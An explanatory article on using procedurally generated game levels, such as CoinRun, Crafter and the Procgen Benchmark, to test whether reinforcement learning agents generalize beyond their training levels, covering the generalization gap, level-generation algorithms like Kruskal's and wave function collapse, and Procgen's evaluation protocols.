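# Procedurally Generated Environments as Tests of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning

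## Why agents need separate training and test levels

A procedurally generated environment is a simulated task, usually a game, whose levels come from an algorithm instead of a human designer. Researchers use these environments in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, to find out whether the program has learned a skill or only memorized its training levels. An algorithm can generate thousands or millions of levels of the same game, so researchers can train the program on some and test it on others. This split is routine in most of machine learning, but reinforcement learning researchers were slow to adopt it, and for years the field's best-known results came from programs tested on the same games they had trained on.

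### Agents, episodes and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is the simulated world around it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, describes a loop between the two. The agent receives an observation, typically the screen image in a video game, and picks an action. The environment then changes and produces a new observation and a reward, a number that rates how well things are going. An environment step is one pass through this loop. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is nearly always a neural network whose weights change during training.

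An episode is one complete run, such as a game from its first screen to the loss of the last life. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight during training, but researchers usually report the unweighted sum, which is what "return" means here.

Researchers measure training length in environment steps or, for Atari, in video frames. Counting episodes would be unfair because in many games a better agent survives longer and so gets more practice from each one. The customary Atari budget of 200 million frames is about 38 days of continuous play. In procedurally generated environments, researchers usually train agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy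 and using that experience to improve the policy. A clipping rule discourages large changes in any one update.

### What a high Atari score can hide

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games released in 2013, became the standard testbed for agents that learn from pixels. The original console had no source of randomness, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that almost every game starts in the same state and gives the same outcome for the same sequence of actions. An agent can therefore score well by replaying a good sequence of button presses without using the screen images.

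Machado and colleagues used an algorithm they call the Brute to show that memorization can earn high scores in some Atari games. The Brute stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried in a branching tree, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to find a better one. What it stores is useless in situations it has not already met. After 50 million frames, it averaged 6,909 points in *Asterix*, against 3,501 for DQN, the neural-network agent that had made Atari a famous testbed. In *Space Invaders* it averaged 1,432 against 673. It did worse than DQN in the other three games compared, and barely scored in *Freeway*. Under an earlier evaluation protocol, however, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

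Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a remedy. At each step, with probability 0.25, the environment ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. The Brute's scores fell sharply, to 308 points in *Asterix* and 148 in *Space Invaders*, while DQN stayed close to its old scores. Sticky actions are on by default in current versions of the Atari environment. According to its documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 25% was the highest rate at which human play-testers could not detect any lag.

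Sticky actions expose an agent that replays button presses. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested whether they also expose a neural network that has memorized its levels. They used small grid mazes in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. Each level had a number that fixed its layout. The researchers trained agents on 10 to 10,000 levels and tested them on a separate pool. In a second version, they scrambled the training levels by flipping the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, keeping the same flips every time a given level appeared. A scrambled level contains no rule that would help on any other level, so a high score on it can only come from memory. The best possible return was 2.1 throughout, and the figures below are averages over the top three agents with convolutional networks,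 the standard kind for images.

| Training levels | Ordinary mazes, training return | Ordinary mazes, test return | Scrambled mazes, training return | Scrambled mazes, test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

On ordinary mazes, all four groups of agents have perfect training returns, so only the test returns, which range from useless to perfect, show how the groups differ. I think the scrambled columns are more worrying, because the agents earned nearly the maximum return on a thousand levels that contained nothing general to learn.

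Zhang and colleagues then took agents that did badly on the test levels and reran them on their training levels with sticky actions, random starting positions or both, and the scores stayed high. A repeated move pushes the agent only slightly off its path, and the network can handle that without special training. Randomness within a level therefore exposes the Brute but not a network that has memorized its levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) reports a similarly large drop when agents were trained on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in Atari, and the sequence was then shuffled.

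### Levels as contexts

Researchers usually formalize this setting as a contextual Markov decision process, or contextual MDP. In a hypothetical maze game with a million numbered levels, the controls and the reward of one point per coin are the same in every level, but the walls and coins are in different places. Each episode begins with the choice of a level number, which stays fixed until the episode ends. Each level is a separate decision problem, the game is the whole family of these problems, and the level number is the context that identifies each one.

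Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced the idea in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, using websites as their motivating example. A visitor's age, location and device affect how they respond to what the site shows, but these stay fixed during a visit.

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) A contextual MDP adds a set of contexts C and a distribution p(c) over them. Each context c selects one process, M_c. These processes share the same states and actions, but their transitions, rewards and starting states may differ. In the maze game, C is the set of numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, and p(c) is one in a million for each.

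*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the full state as a pair (s, c), where c is the context. It formalizes the rule that a level cannot change mid-episode by requiring the probability of moving from (s, c) to (s′, c′) to be zero whenever c′ differs from c. The context may be a seed, as in the maze game, or a list of explicit parameters such as maze size and number of coins. The agent usually does not see the context. If it did, and there were few contexts, it could learn a separate solution for each one, as Hallak and colleagues point out.

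A researcher splits the game by picking a training set C_train and a test set C_test from C, say 500 level numbers for training and 1,000 different ones for testing. The researcher then rescales the probabilities within each set to sum to one, so each training level has a probability of 1/500. R(π, C_train) is the average return of policy π over levels drawn from C_train, and R(π, C_test) is the same average over C_test.

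In classic Atari practice, C contains only one level for a given game, so C_train and C_test are the same set. Sticky actions make the transitions within that level random, but they do not add a second level.

### The generalization gap

The generalization gap is the difference between the two averages:

Gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

Suppose each level of the maze game holds ten coins. A trained agent averages 9.0 coins on the training levels and 6.5 on the test levels, so its gap is 2.5, and about a quarter of its training score does not carry over to new mazes. An agent that presses buttons at random averages 3.0 coins on both sets of levels, so its gap is 0.

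The random agent ranks first if we compare only the gap between training and test returns, because it plays equally badly on both sets of levels. The test returns rank the two agents correctly, with 3.0 for the random agent and 6.5 for the other. The gap is therefore nearly useless without the test return. Cobbe and colleagues found games in their own suite where the gap was fairly small only because agents did poorly on both training and test levels.

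The gap can also shrink without the agent getting any better at unseen mazes. If a change to the training method lowers the first agent's training return from 9.0 to 7.5 and leaves its test return at 6.5, the gap falls from 2.5 to 1.0. And when the test levels happen to be easier than the training levels, the gap understates how much the agent memorized.

Kirk and colleagues recommend test return as the main measure and the gap between training and test return as a supplement. They consider the gap useful because benchmark games are often very unlike the tasks people eventually want agents for, and someone who moves an algorithm to a new task may care most that test performance there will not fall far below training performance. An agent that scored 6.8 in training and 6.4 in testing might then be a better choice than the one that scored 9.0 and 6.5. That seems reasonable when the test returns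 are this close, but the lack of a gap would be a poor reason to prefer an agent that scored 4.0 on both.

The random agent's score belongs in the report too. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single human-designed level of a *Zelda*-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often below a random policy on test levels. Without the random score, a reader could mistake such a result for weak skill, when the agent would have done better by acting at random.

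### What the test levels have in common with the training levels

Most of these tests are zero-shot, which means the agent is scored on the test levels without first training on them. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) describes this condition as the network receiving no gradient updates, so its weights don't change after training. An agent with a memory may still use it within an episode. In the maze game, it could remember a dead end it had walked into and avoid it for the rest of the episode. It may not practise the level and try again with an improved policy.

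However, "new levels" can mean two things. In an in-distribution test, the training and test levels are separate draws from the same distribution. The 500 and 1,000 maze numbers above would qualify if the researcher picked both sets at random from the million. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this kind of test with CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. The gap between training and test performance there clearly measures overfitting, because the two sets of levels differ only by chance. Agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. Sharing a distribution does not eliminate the gap, because a finite set of levels always has quirks that an agent can exploit.

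In an out-of-distribution test, the test levels come from a different distribution than the training levels. The researcher might train on 10×10 mazes and test on 20×20 mazes, change the color of the walls, or make the floor slippery. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the term "out-of-distribution" doesn't specify what changed, which could be the starting states, the observations, the dynamics, the rewards, or a combination. A drop in return on bigger mazes probably has a different cause than a drop on recolored ones. If levels have explicit parameters, researchers can also choose whether to test values inside or outside the training range.

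Agents may also do worse on out-of-distribution levels because those levels are harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making Atari games easier. They overwrote values in the games' memory so that, for example, the cars in *Freeway* stood still, or the opponent in *Pong* froze whenever the ball was heading for the agent. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Even IMPALA, the least affected of the agents that learn from pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10 of 15 games. Human volunteers, after 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original game, did better on the easier version in 13 of the 15.

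Such a test can catch shortcuts like one that agents learn in *Pong*. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents use the paddle's position to judge where the ball is. This shortcut always works in ordinary *Pong*, so testing agents on held-out ordinary games would never have exposed it.

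## How a generator turns a seed into a level

Splitting seeds into a training set and a test set is useful only if the generator turns different seeds into different levels. A seed is the starting value for a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers from that value. The level generator uses these numbers in order to set the features of the level. In a maze game, the first number might set the size of the maze, the next few hundred might set the order in which walls are removed, and later ones might set the position of the goal. The same seed produces the same level every time, as long as the program doesn't change, but the levels from seeds 7 and 8 are usually no more alike than those from seeds 7 and 7,000.

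A seed can also fix what happens once play begins. In Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, a single integer determines all the randomness in an episode. The program computes that integer from an initial seed and the episode number (Hafner, 2021, *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*). In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues' suite of 16 games, the enemies in the Pac-Man-like game *Chaser* make random-looking moves that depend on the level's seed.

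### Mazes

A perfect maze has exactly one path between any two cells, so it has no loops and no closed-off areas. Mathematicians call such a set of connections a spanning tree. Kruskal's algorithm, which dates from 1956 and had nothing to do with mazes originally, builds one as follows:

1. Put a wall between every pair of neighboring cells and give each cell its own label.
2. Shuffle the list of walls, using the random numbers that follow from the seed.
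3. Go through the list. If the cells on the two sides of a wall have different labels, remove the wall and give both groups of connected cells the same label. If the labels already match, a path between the two cells exists, so leave the wall standing.

On a 3×3 grid there are 12 walls between neighbors. Eight come down and four stay, whatever the shuffle.

Three Procgen games use this method. In *Maze*, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes from 3×3 to 25×25, with every size equally likely. *Heist* adds colored locks and keys. *Chaser* starts from a Kruskal maze and removes more walls until no dead ends remain. Removing walls creates loops, which can shorten the shortest route but still make a maze harder to solve, according to *Maze Creation*, a set of University of Illinois course notes.

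### Caves, rooms and terrain

Cellular automata produce caves. The program fills a grid with random rock and open space, then updates each square based on its neighbors. A typical rule turns a square into rock if at least five of the eight squares around it are rock. After a few rounds, the noise clumps into caverns with smooth walls. Procgen uses this method in *CaveFlyer*, where the agent steers a spaceship, and in *Jumper*, where a rabbit looks for a carrot. *Jumper* starts from a maze-like pattern instead of pure noise.

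Recursive division produces rooms by drawing a wall across an empty rectangle at a random position, leaving one gap in it, and repeating the process in the two halves until the spaces are small enough. Walter Pullen's maze reference on the website Astrolog describes it as one of the fastest maze algorithms, with the drawback that long straight walls cross the interior. Procgen's *Dodgeball* also builds its rooms recursively.

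For open terrain, a generator can use smooth noise, a function that assigns random numbers to points on the map, with similar numbers for nearby points. Dividing the numbers into ranges produces connected regions, such as water where values are low and mountains where they are high. Crafter uses a version called OpenSimplex noise to lay out lakes, forests, mountains and caves on a 64×64 grid. It then places objects within each region, with equal probability at every location, so trees appear in forests and skeletons in caves.

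### Tiles, search and learned generators

Wave function collapse builds a level from a set of tiles and a list of which tiles may touch. Every square in the grid starts with all the tiles as options. The program picks a square, usually one with few options left, and sets it to one of them at random. It then removes the options that no longer fit from neighboring squares, continues outward across the grid, and repeats the process with another square. If a square runs out of options, the program has to back up or start again. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, used the method to generate maps for a wheeled robot, with separate rules for warehouses, caverns, labyrinths and scattered obstacles.

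Other generators make many candidate levels, score each with a formula, keep the best, alter them at random and repeat. The formula can reward anything the designer can measure, such as the length of the shortest solution. Julian Togelius and colleagues surveyed this approach under the name search-based procedural content generation. Risi and Togelius review these and other methods in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019), and argue that generated content can make learned skills more general.

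A generator can also be a trained model. *Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning (PCGML)* (2017) uses that name for models trained on existing content, such as a network that learns from a platform game's levels and produces new ones in the same style. Training these models is often difficult because most games have few levels to learn from. *PCGRL*, by Khalifa and colleagues, needs no example levels. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that edits a level tile by tile, with a reward based on how much closer each edit brings the level to a target.

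Procgen and Crafter generate levels without search or trained models, probably because generation has to be fast when every training episode needs a new level. Other suites combine generated parts with designed ones. NetHack does this through its level-description language, and ProcTHOR does it when furnishing houses. Search is more common in methods that adapt the training levels to the learner.

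### Making sure a level can be solved

The safest approach is to generate levels in a way that guarantees they can be solved. A perfect maze connects every cell to every other, so the goal can be placed in any cell. In Procgen's *Climber* and *Ninja*, the generator adds platforms one at a time, each within reach of the agent's jump.

A generator that adds enemies and locks needs further constraints. *Heist* restricts where keys and locks may go, and *Climber* leaves out any enemy that would make the level impossible. *Jumper* never places two obstacles next to each other, because they could block a passage. It also roughens long vertical walls, which gives the rabbit ledges to climb.

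When neither approach is enough, the program can generate a level, run a path-finding check, and discard the level if the check fails. Jestel and colleagues instead keep each map but use only its largest connected open area. They do this because their generator uses wave function collapse, which guarantees that neighboring tiles match but not that open areas connect.

Discarding levels that fail the check can change the proportion of each type of level. Suppose half of a cave generator's candidates are open and half are cramped, and 90% of the open ones pass but only 30% of the cramped ones do. Three quarters of the remaining levels are then open. The agent trains on an easier set of levels than the generator would produce without the check, although the training and test levels still come from the same distribution.

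Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game are solvable, but they do not guarantee it. In about 7% of *Jumper* levels, the rabbit starts on top of an enemy or the carrot, so the episode ends after one step whatever the agent does. In about 0.5% of *CaveFlyer* levels, the ship starts beside an enemy and is destroyed at once. The developers kept these faults so that new results would stay comparable with published ones. Such levels should be about equally common in training and testing, so they hardly affect the generalization gap, but even a perfect agent loses some of them.

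### How the method affects difficulty

Procgen's easy and hard settings each define a distribution of levels, and difficulty varies widely within both. In *Maze*, much of the variation must come from size, because a 25×25 maze has about 70 times the area of a 3×3 one. The cheese is also placed at random, so it may be next to the mouse or at the far end of the maze. Crafter's worlds vary for a similar reason, because iron and diamonds may be close to the player or far away.

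The algorithm matters even when the size is fixed. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are from Astrolog. The last is from Bellot, Cautrès and colleagues (2021), who generated 1,000 mazes of 40×40 cells with each algorithm for *How to Generate Perfect Mazes?*

| Algorithm | Dead ends (% of cells) | Solution path (% of cells) | Difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruskal | 30 | 4.1 | 33.9 |
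| Wilson | 29 | 4.5 | 35.2 |
| Recursive division | 23 | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| Recursive backtracker | 10 | 19.0 | 31.7 |

The recursive backtracker digs one winding corridor until it gets stuck, then returns to the last cell with an undug neighbor and continues from there. Its mazes have few dead ends but very long solutions. The difficulty score combines the lengths and turns of the solution and its side branches on a logarithmic scale. It is meant for people solving mazes on paper, and Bellot and colleagues concede that it has no strong scientific basis. The length of the solution may matter more for a reinforcement learning agent, because an untrained agent has to reach the goal by chance before it receives any reward. By that measure, the backtracker's mazes are much harder than Kruskal's, though their difficulty scores are nearly the same.

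The other methods also have settings that shift difficulty. Starting a cellular automaton with more rock makes the caves narrower. With wave function collapse, the range of difficulty depends on the tile set, and one set can mix open areas with tight corridors. A search-based generator can target a chosen difficulty directly, but the levels it keeps may all resemble one another.

### When different seeds give the same level

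Small grids allow few mazes. OEIS's *A116469*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives a formula for the number of perfect mazes on an m×n grid. It is the product, over h from 1 to m − 1 and k from 1 to n − 1, of

4 sin²(hπ/2m) + 4 sin²(kπ/2n)

For a 3×3 grid, each of the two terms can be 1 or 3, so the product is (1+1)(1+3)(3+1)(3+3) = 192.

Suppose that every maze is equally likely, that seeds give independent draws, and that mazes with the same walls count as the same maze, regardless of where the start and goal are. A given maze is then missing from 200 training levels with probability (1 − 1/N)^200, where N is the number of possible mazes. The expected share of mazes that the training set covers is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/N)^200.

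| Grid | Perfect mazes | Covered by 200 seeds | Covered by 100,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3×3 | 192 | 65% | 100% |
| 4×4 | 100,352 | 0.2% | 63% |
| 5×5 | 557,568,000 | 0.00004% | 0.02% |

On the 3×3 grid, 200 seeds give only about 124 different mazes. About 65% of the mazes generated from new test seeds would already have appeared in training, so a good test score would be weak evidence of generalization.

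Repeats are rarer if two levels count as the same only when their start and goal also match. The start and goal can occupy any two of the nine cells, which gives 72 arrangements per maze and 13,824 levels in total. 200 seeds cover about 1.4% of these. But an agent that has memorized a maze's corridors may still benefit when the same maze returns with the goal somewhere else.

Kruskal's algorithm does not produce all mazes with equal probability, as a grid of two rows and three columns shows. The grid has seven walls between cells, and every perfect maze keeps two of them. The last wall in the shuffled list always stays, because all the cells are already connected when the algorithm reaches it. With probability 1/7, this is the wall between the two middle cells, and the second wall that stays is equally likely to be any of the other six. If the last wall is one of those six, removing all the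 other walls would create one loop of four openings, and the second wall that stays is equally likely to be any of those four. Adding up the cases gives a probability of 5/84 for each of the six mazes that keep the middle wall and 6/84 for each of the nine that don't, so each of the nine is 20% more common than each of the six.

*Balanced spanning trees of the 2-by-N grid* (2025) measures the same bias by going through every possible shuffle. On this grid, the chance that a maze can be split into equal halves by closing one opening is 4/7 under Kruskal's algorithm, compared with 6/10 if all mazes are equally likely. On larger grids, some programs that draw electoral districts from random spanning trees produce more compact districts with Kruskal's algorithm than with uniform sampling, according to Tapp (2024) in *On the Minimum Spanning Tree Distribution in Grids*. Kruskal's algorithm tends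 to favor mazes in which neighboring cells are also close together by path. Wilson's algorithm, which builds a maze from random walks with the loops erased, makes every maze equally likely.

In the 3×3 example, a mild bias means that 200 seeds cover slightly less than 65% of the mazes. A test maze is also slightly more likely to repeat a training maze, because the favored mazes turn up in both sets. The bias hardly matters on large grids. Tapp proves an upper limit on the probability of any single maze, and for a 25×25 grid that limit is below 1 in 10^110.

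In Procgen's *Maze*, the number of test levels that repeat the walls of a training level depends on how size is measured. If a 3×3 maze has nine open cells, there are 23 possible sizes, and a training set of 500 levels contains about 22 levels of the smallest size. Roughly one test level in 200 is then a repeat. But if walls take up squares, as they do in many tile-based games, a 3×3 maze has room for only four cells, and there are 12 sizes. The training set then contains all four possible mazes of the smallest size and about a fifth of those of the next size, and roughly one test level in ten is a repeat. These figures again assume equally likely mazes and ignore where the cheese is. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by comparing the levels directly and removing repeats from the test set.

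### Training on one generator and testing on another

Unlimited levels from one generator can still be too much alike. Jestel and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that steers by laser distance readings and has to reach a goal without hitting anything. They used four generators:

- The sparse generator scatters obstacles over open ground and keeps a minimum distance between them.
- The maze generator builds a perfect maze with Prim's algorithm, a relative of Kruskal's, and then removes some walls.
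- The graph generator connects random points with corridors that meet at irregular angles, and uses a spanning tree to make sure that all of them connect.
- The fourth generator uses wave function collapse (WFC).

They trained one policy on each of the four generators and a fifth on all four, using PPO for 100 million environment steps per policy. The simulator replaced the maps with new ones every million steps, so memorizing individual maps was unlikely to help much. They then tested each policy on 1,000 test maps from each generator. The table shows the percentage of test runs that reached the goal, averaged over three training runs. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the generator that the policy trained on.

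| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | WFC | All four | Unfamiliar generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 | 34.5 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 | 64.0 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 75.0 |
| WFC | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 | 83.7 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 | – |

The policy trained on sparse maps would have scored 99.5% on an ordinary held-out test of sparse maps. In mazes, it drove straight at the goal and hit a wall in 96.7% of runs. The policy trained in mazes transferred much better, scoring 84.6% on sparse maps. But it had learned to move fast along corridors, and in open space it tended to overshoot the goal and circle it until time ran out.

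The WFC policy did best on unfamiliar generators, which fits the wide variety of its training maps. However, its tile sets included a labyrinth, so mazes were not entirely new to it. It solved 58.9% of mazes, compared with 93.4% of its own maps, but mazes are hard, and even the policy trained on them solved only 75.1%.

The policy trained on all four generators came within 0.4 percentage points of each specialist or beat it, with the same total amount of training. This shows that one policy can learn four kinds of map with almost no loss in performance. Jestel and colleagues conclude that a variety of generators is the most important factor for generalization, but they tested this policy only on generators it had trained on. They would have had to keep one generator out of training to find out whether variety helps with a new kind of map.

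A second experiment suggests that variety was not the main obstacle in mazes. The researchers again trained on all four generators, but this time they rewarded progress along a planned route to the goal. The basic policy solved 70.3% of mazes. It solved 81.0% when given a memory, and 98.8% when given directions from a route planner instead of a memory.

They also ran several of the original policies on a real robot without further training. The policy trained on all four generators crossed a cluttered room with tables, traffic cones and footballs, none of which had appeared in simulation. In a maze-like course, it drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal, while a policy with memory explored two dead ends and then found the way to the goal.

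## Splitting levels by seed: the Procgen Benchmark

The simplest way to test generalization is to keep one generator and give it different seeds for training and testing. Researchers at OpenAI did this in 2018 with a single platform game, CoinRun. A year later they extended the idea to the 16 games of the Procgen Benchmark, which is still widely used.

### CoinRun

A CoinRun character starts at the far left of the level, and a coin lies at the far right. Between them are saws, patrolling enemies and chasms, and touching any of these ends the episode. Collecting the coin gives the only reward. The generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the length of the level and the number of obstacles. Later researchers moved the coin and found that its fixed position also matters.

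*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compares agents trained on nine different sets of levels. Eight were fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. The ninth was effectively unlimited, with about four billion possible seeds, and an agent training on it encountered about 2 million different levels. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million environment steps.

The researchers also compared Nature-CNN, the small three-layer network from the original DQN work on Atari, with the deeper IMPALA network. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

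| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, the deeper network has no advantage. With 4,000, its gap is about 2 points, compared with about 12 for Nature-CNN. So the number of levels an agent can overfit depends on the network. It also depends on the game. In RandomMazes, a maze game in which the agent sees only a 9×9 patch around itself, the IMPALA network with added memory still had a 12-point gap at 16,000 levels, and the gap closed only at 128,000.

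The researchers then tried several remedies on agents with 500 training levels. Four came from ordinary machine learning:

- L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights in the network
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- data augmentation, here covering random rectangles of the screen with random colors
- batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers

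All four helped, though dropout helped less than L2 regularization. Combining the three methods other than dropout was only slightly better than using the best one alone, so they may all address the same weakness.

Randomness during training helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices unpredictable. Agents learned more slowly this way, so these runs lasted 512 million steps. Training with random actions can make memorization less useful, even though testing with them, as with sticky actions, may not expose a network that has memorized its levels.

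### Sixteen games with one interface

Results from CoinRun alone might not hold for other games, so Cobbe and colleagues built 15 more and gave all 16 the same interface. The agent sees a 64×64 color image and chooses among 15 actions, so researchers can use the same network and training program for every game. Many of the actions are redundant. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, counts between 4 and 11 with distinct effects, depending on the game.

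The games resemble Atari games, and most of the challenge is recognizing objects and reacting to them. By default they require little or no memory, but six have a harder variant that requires it. The simulator runs thousands of steps per second on one processor core, including the time to draw the images.

The last two columns below are the constants that researchers use to rescale returns in easy mode.

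| Game | Task | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoinRun* | Run and jump to the coin | 5 | 10 |
| *StarPilot* | Shoot enemies and dodge their fire | 2.5 | 64 |
| *CaveFlyer* | Steer a ship through caves to a friendly ship | 3.5 | 12 |
| *Dodgeball* | Hit enemies with balls without touching a wall | 1.5 | 19 |
| *FruitBot* | Collect fruit and avoid other objects | −1.5 | 32.4 |
| *Chaser* | Collect orbs in a maze and avoid enemies | 0.5 | 13 |
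| *Miner* | Dig for diamonds among falling boulders | 1.5 | 13 |
| *Jumper* | Find a carrot with the help of a compass | 3 | 10 |
| *Leaper* | Cross a road and a river | 3 | 10 |
| *Maze* | Find the cheese | 5 | 10 |
| *BigFish* | Eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones | 1 | 40 |
| *Heist* | Collect keys and open locks to reach a gem | 3.5 | 10 |
| *Climber* | Climb platforms and collect stars | 2 | 12.6 |
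| *Plunder* | Sink enemy ships before time runs out | 4.5 | 30 |
| *Ninja* | Jump across ledges to a mushroom | 3.5 | 10 |
| *BossFight* | Dodge a large ship's attacks and destroy it | 0.5 | 13 |

A seed fixes every feature of a level. A researcher can choose level 7 of *CoinRun* but can't request a level with twice as many enemies, so others later built C-Procgen, a version with adjustable parameters.

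### The hard and easy protocols

Cobbe and colleagues recommend two versions of the generalization test:

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels per game | 500 | 200 |
| Environment steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Test levels | Full hard distribution | Full easy distribution |
| GPU time per game with PPO | About 24 hours | About 3 hours |

Agents in the hard protocol usually train for 200 million steps, a budget borrowed from Atari, but this is not a strict limit. A separate test measures sample efficiency, or how quickly agents learn, by both training and testing them on the full distribution of levels.

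The full distribution includes the training levels, but a random draw from billions of seeds will almost never pick one. Some researchers exclude them anyway. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on seeds 0 to 199 in easy mode, tests on seeds from 200 upward, and calls this the standard protocol.

Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels because agents begin to generalize at around that number. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), which announced the suite, puts the threshold at 500 to 1,000 levels. Even a good method might show little generalization if it trained on far fewer. With 10,000 levels, the gap between training and test performance would nearly close, leaving little to improve.

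Procgen offers an easy mode for people with limited computing power, and it has since become the usual choice, probably mainly because it takes less compute. Three training runs on each of the 16 games take about 1,150 GPU-hours in hard mode and about 144 in easy mode, and a paper that compares five methods needs five times as much. Once enough papers had used 200 easy levels, new ones had to do the same to be comparable.

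Researchers who still use hard mode often reduce the number of games or training steps. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 500 hard levels but only eight games and 50 million steps, to save running time. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports results on four games.

### Normalized return

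Raw returns from different games cannot be averaged sensibly. A return of 10 is perfect in *CoinRun* and poor in *StarPilot*. Procgen's normalized return puts every game on roughly the same scale:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R is the agent's average return, and R_min and R_max are the constants for that game and difficulty. In *BigFish* on easy, R_min is 1 and R_max is 40. An agent that averages 3.7 gets (3.7 − 1) / (40 − 1) = 0.07, and one that averages 22.1 gets 21.1 / 39 = 0.54. The score for the whole suite is the mean over the games. Cobbe and colleagues prefer the mean to the median because they designed the games to be similarly difficult, so a few games should not dominate the mean.

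To set the minimum, they trained a policy that could not see the screen. Such a policy can still learn useful habits, like always running right and jumping. In *CoinRun* on easy, it scores 5 out of 10, so it reaches the coin about half the time. A normalized score of zero therefore represents what an agent can learn to do without seeing the screen, and a policy that picks actions at random often scores below that. In Keshari's measurements, random play averages 3.28 in *CoinRun*, or −0.34 after normalization. Later papers do not always make this distinction. *Impoola* (2025), for example, describes the minimum as a random agent's score.

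The maximum reward is obvious in 11 games, such as those with a single reward of 10. For *CaveFlyer*, *Chaser* and *Climber*, Cobbe and colleagues generated many levels and averaged the highest possible reward. *StarPilot* and *FruitBot* have no clear practical limit, so their maximum is the score PPO reached after 8 billion steps with unusually large batches of experience. Cobbe and colleagues judged those policies to be very close to optimal, but a better agent could get a normalized score above 1.

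### How many levels agents need

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment on all 16 games in hard mode, training agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents badly overfit small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap.

Training scores behaved strangely. In most of machine learning, a larger training set is harder to fit, so training performance falls. In many Procgen games it rose once the set passed a certain size. CoinRun-Platforms, a harder relative of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms, shows the same pattern in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*:

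| Training levels | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

An agent trained on 100 levels can memorize them. With 1,600, it has too many to memorize well but too few to learn the game thoroughly. With more levels than that, it gets better at the training levels because skills learned on one level help on the others.

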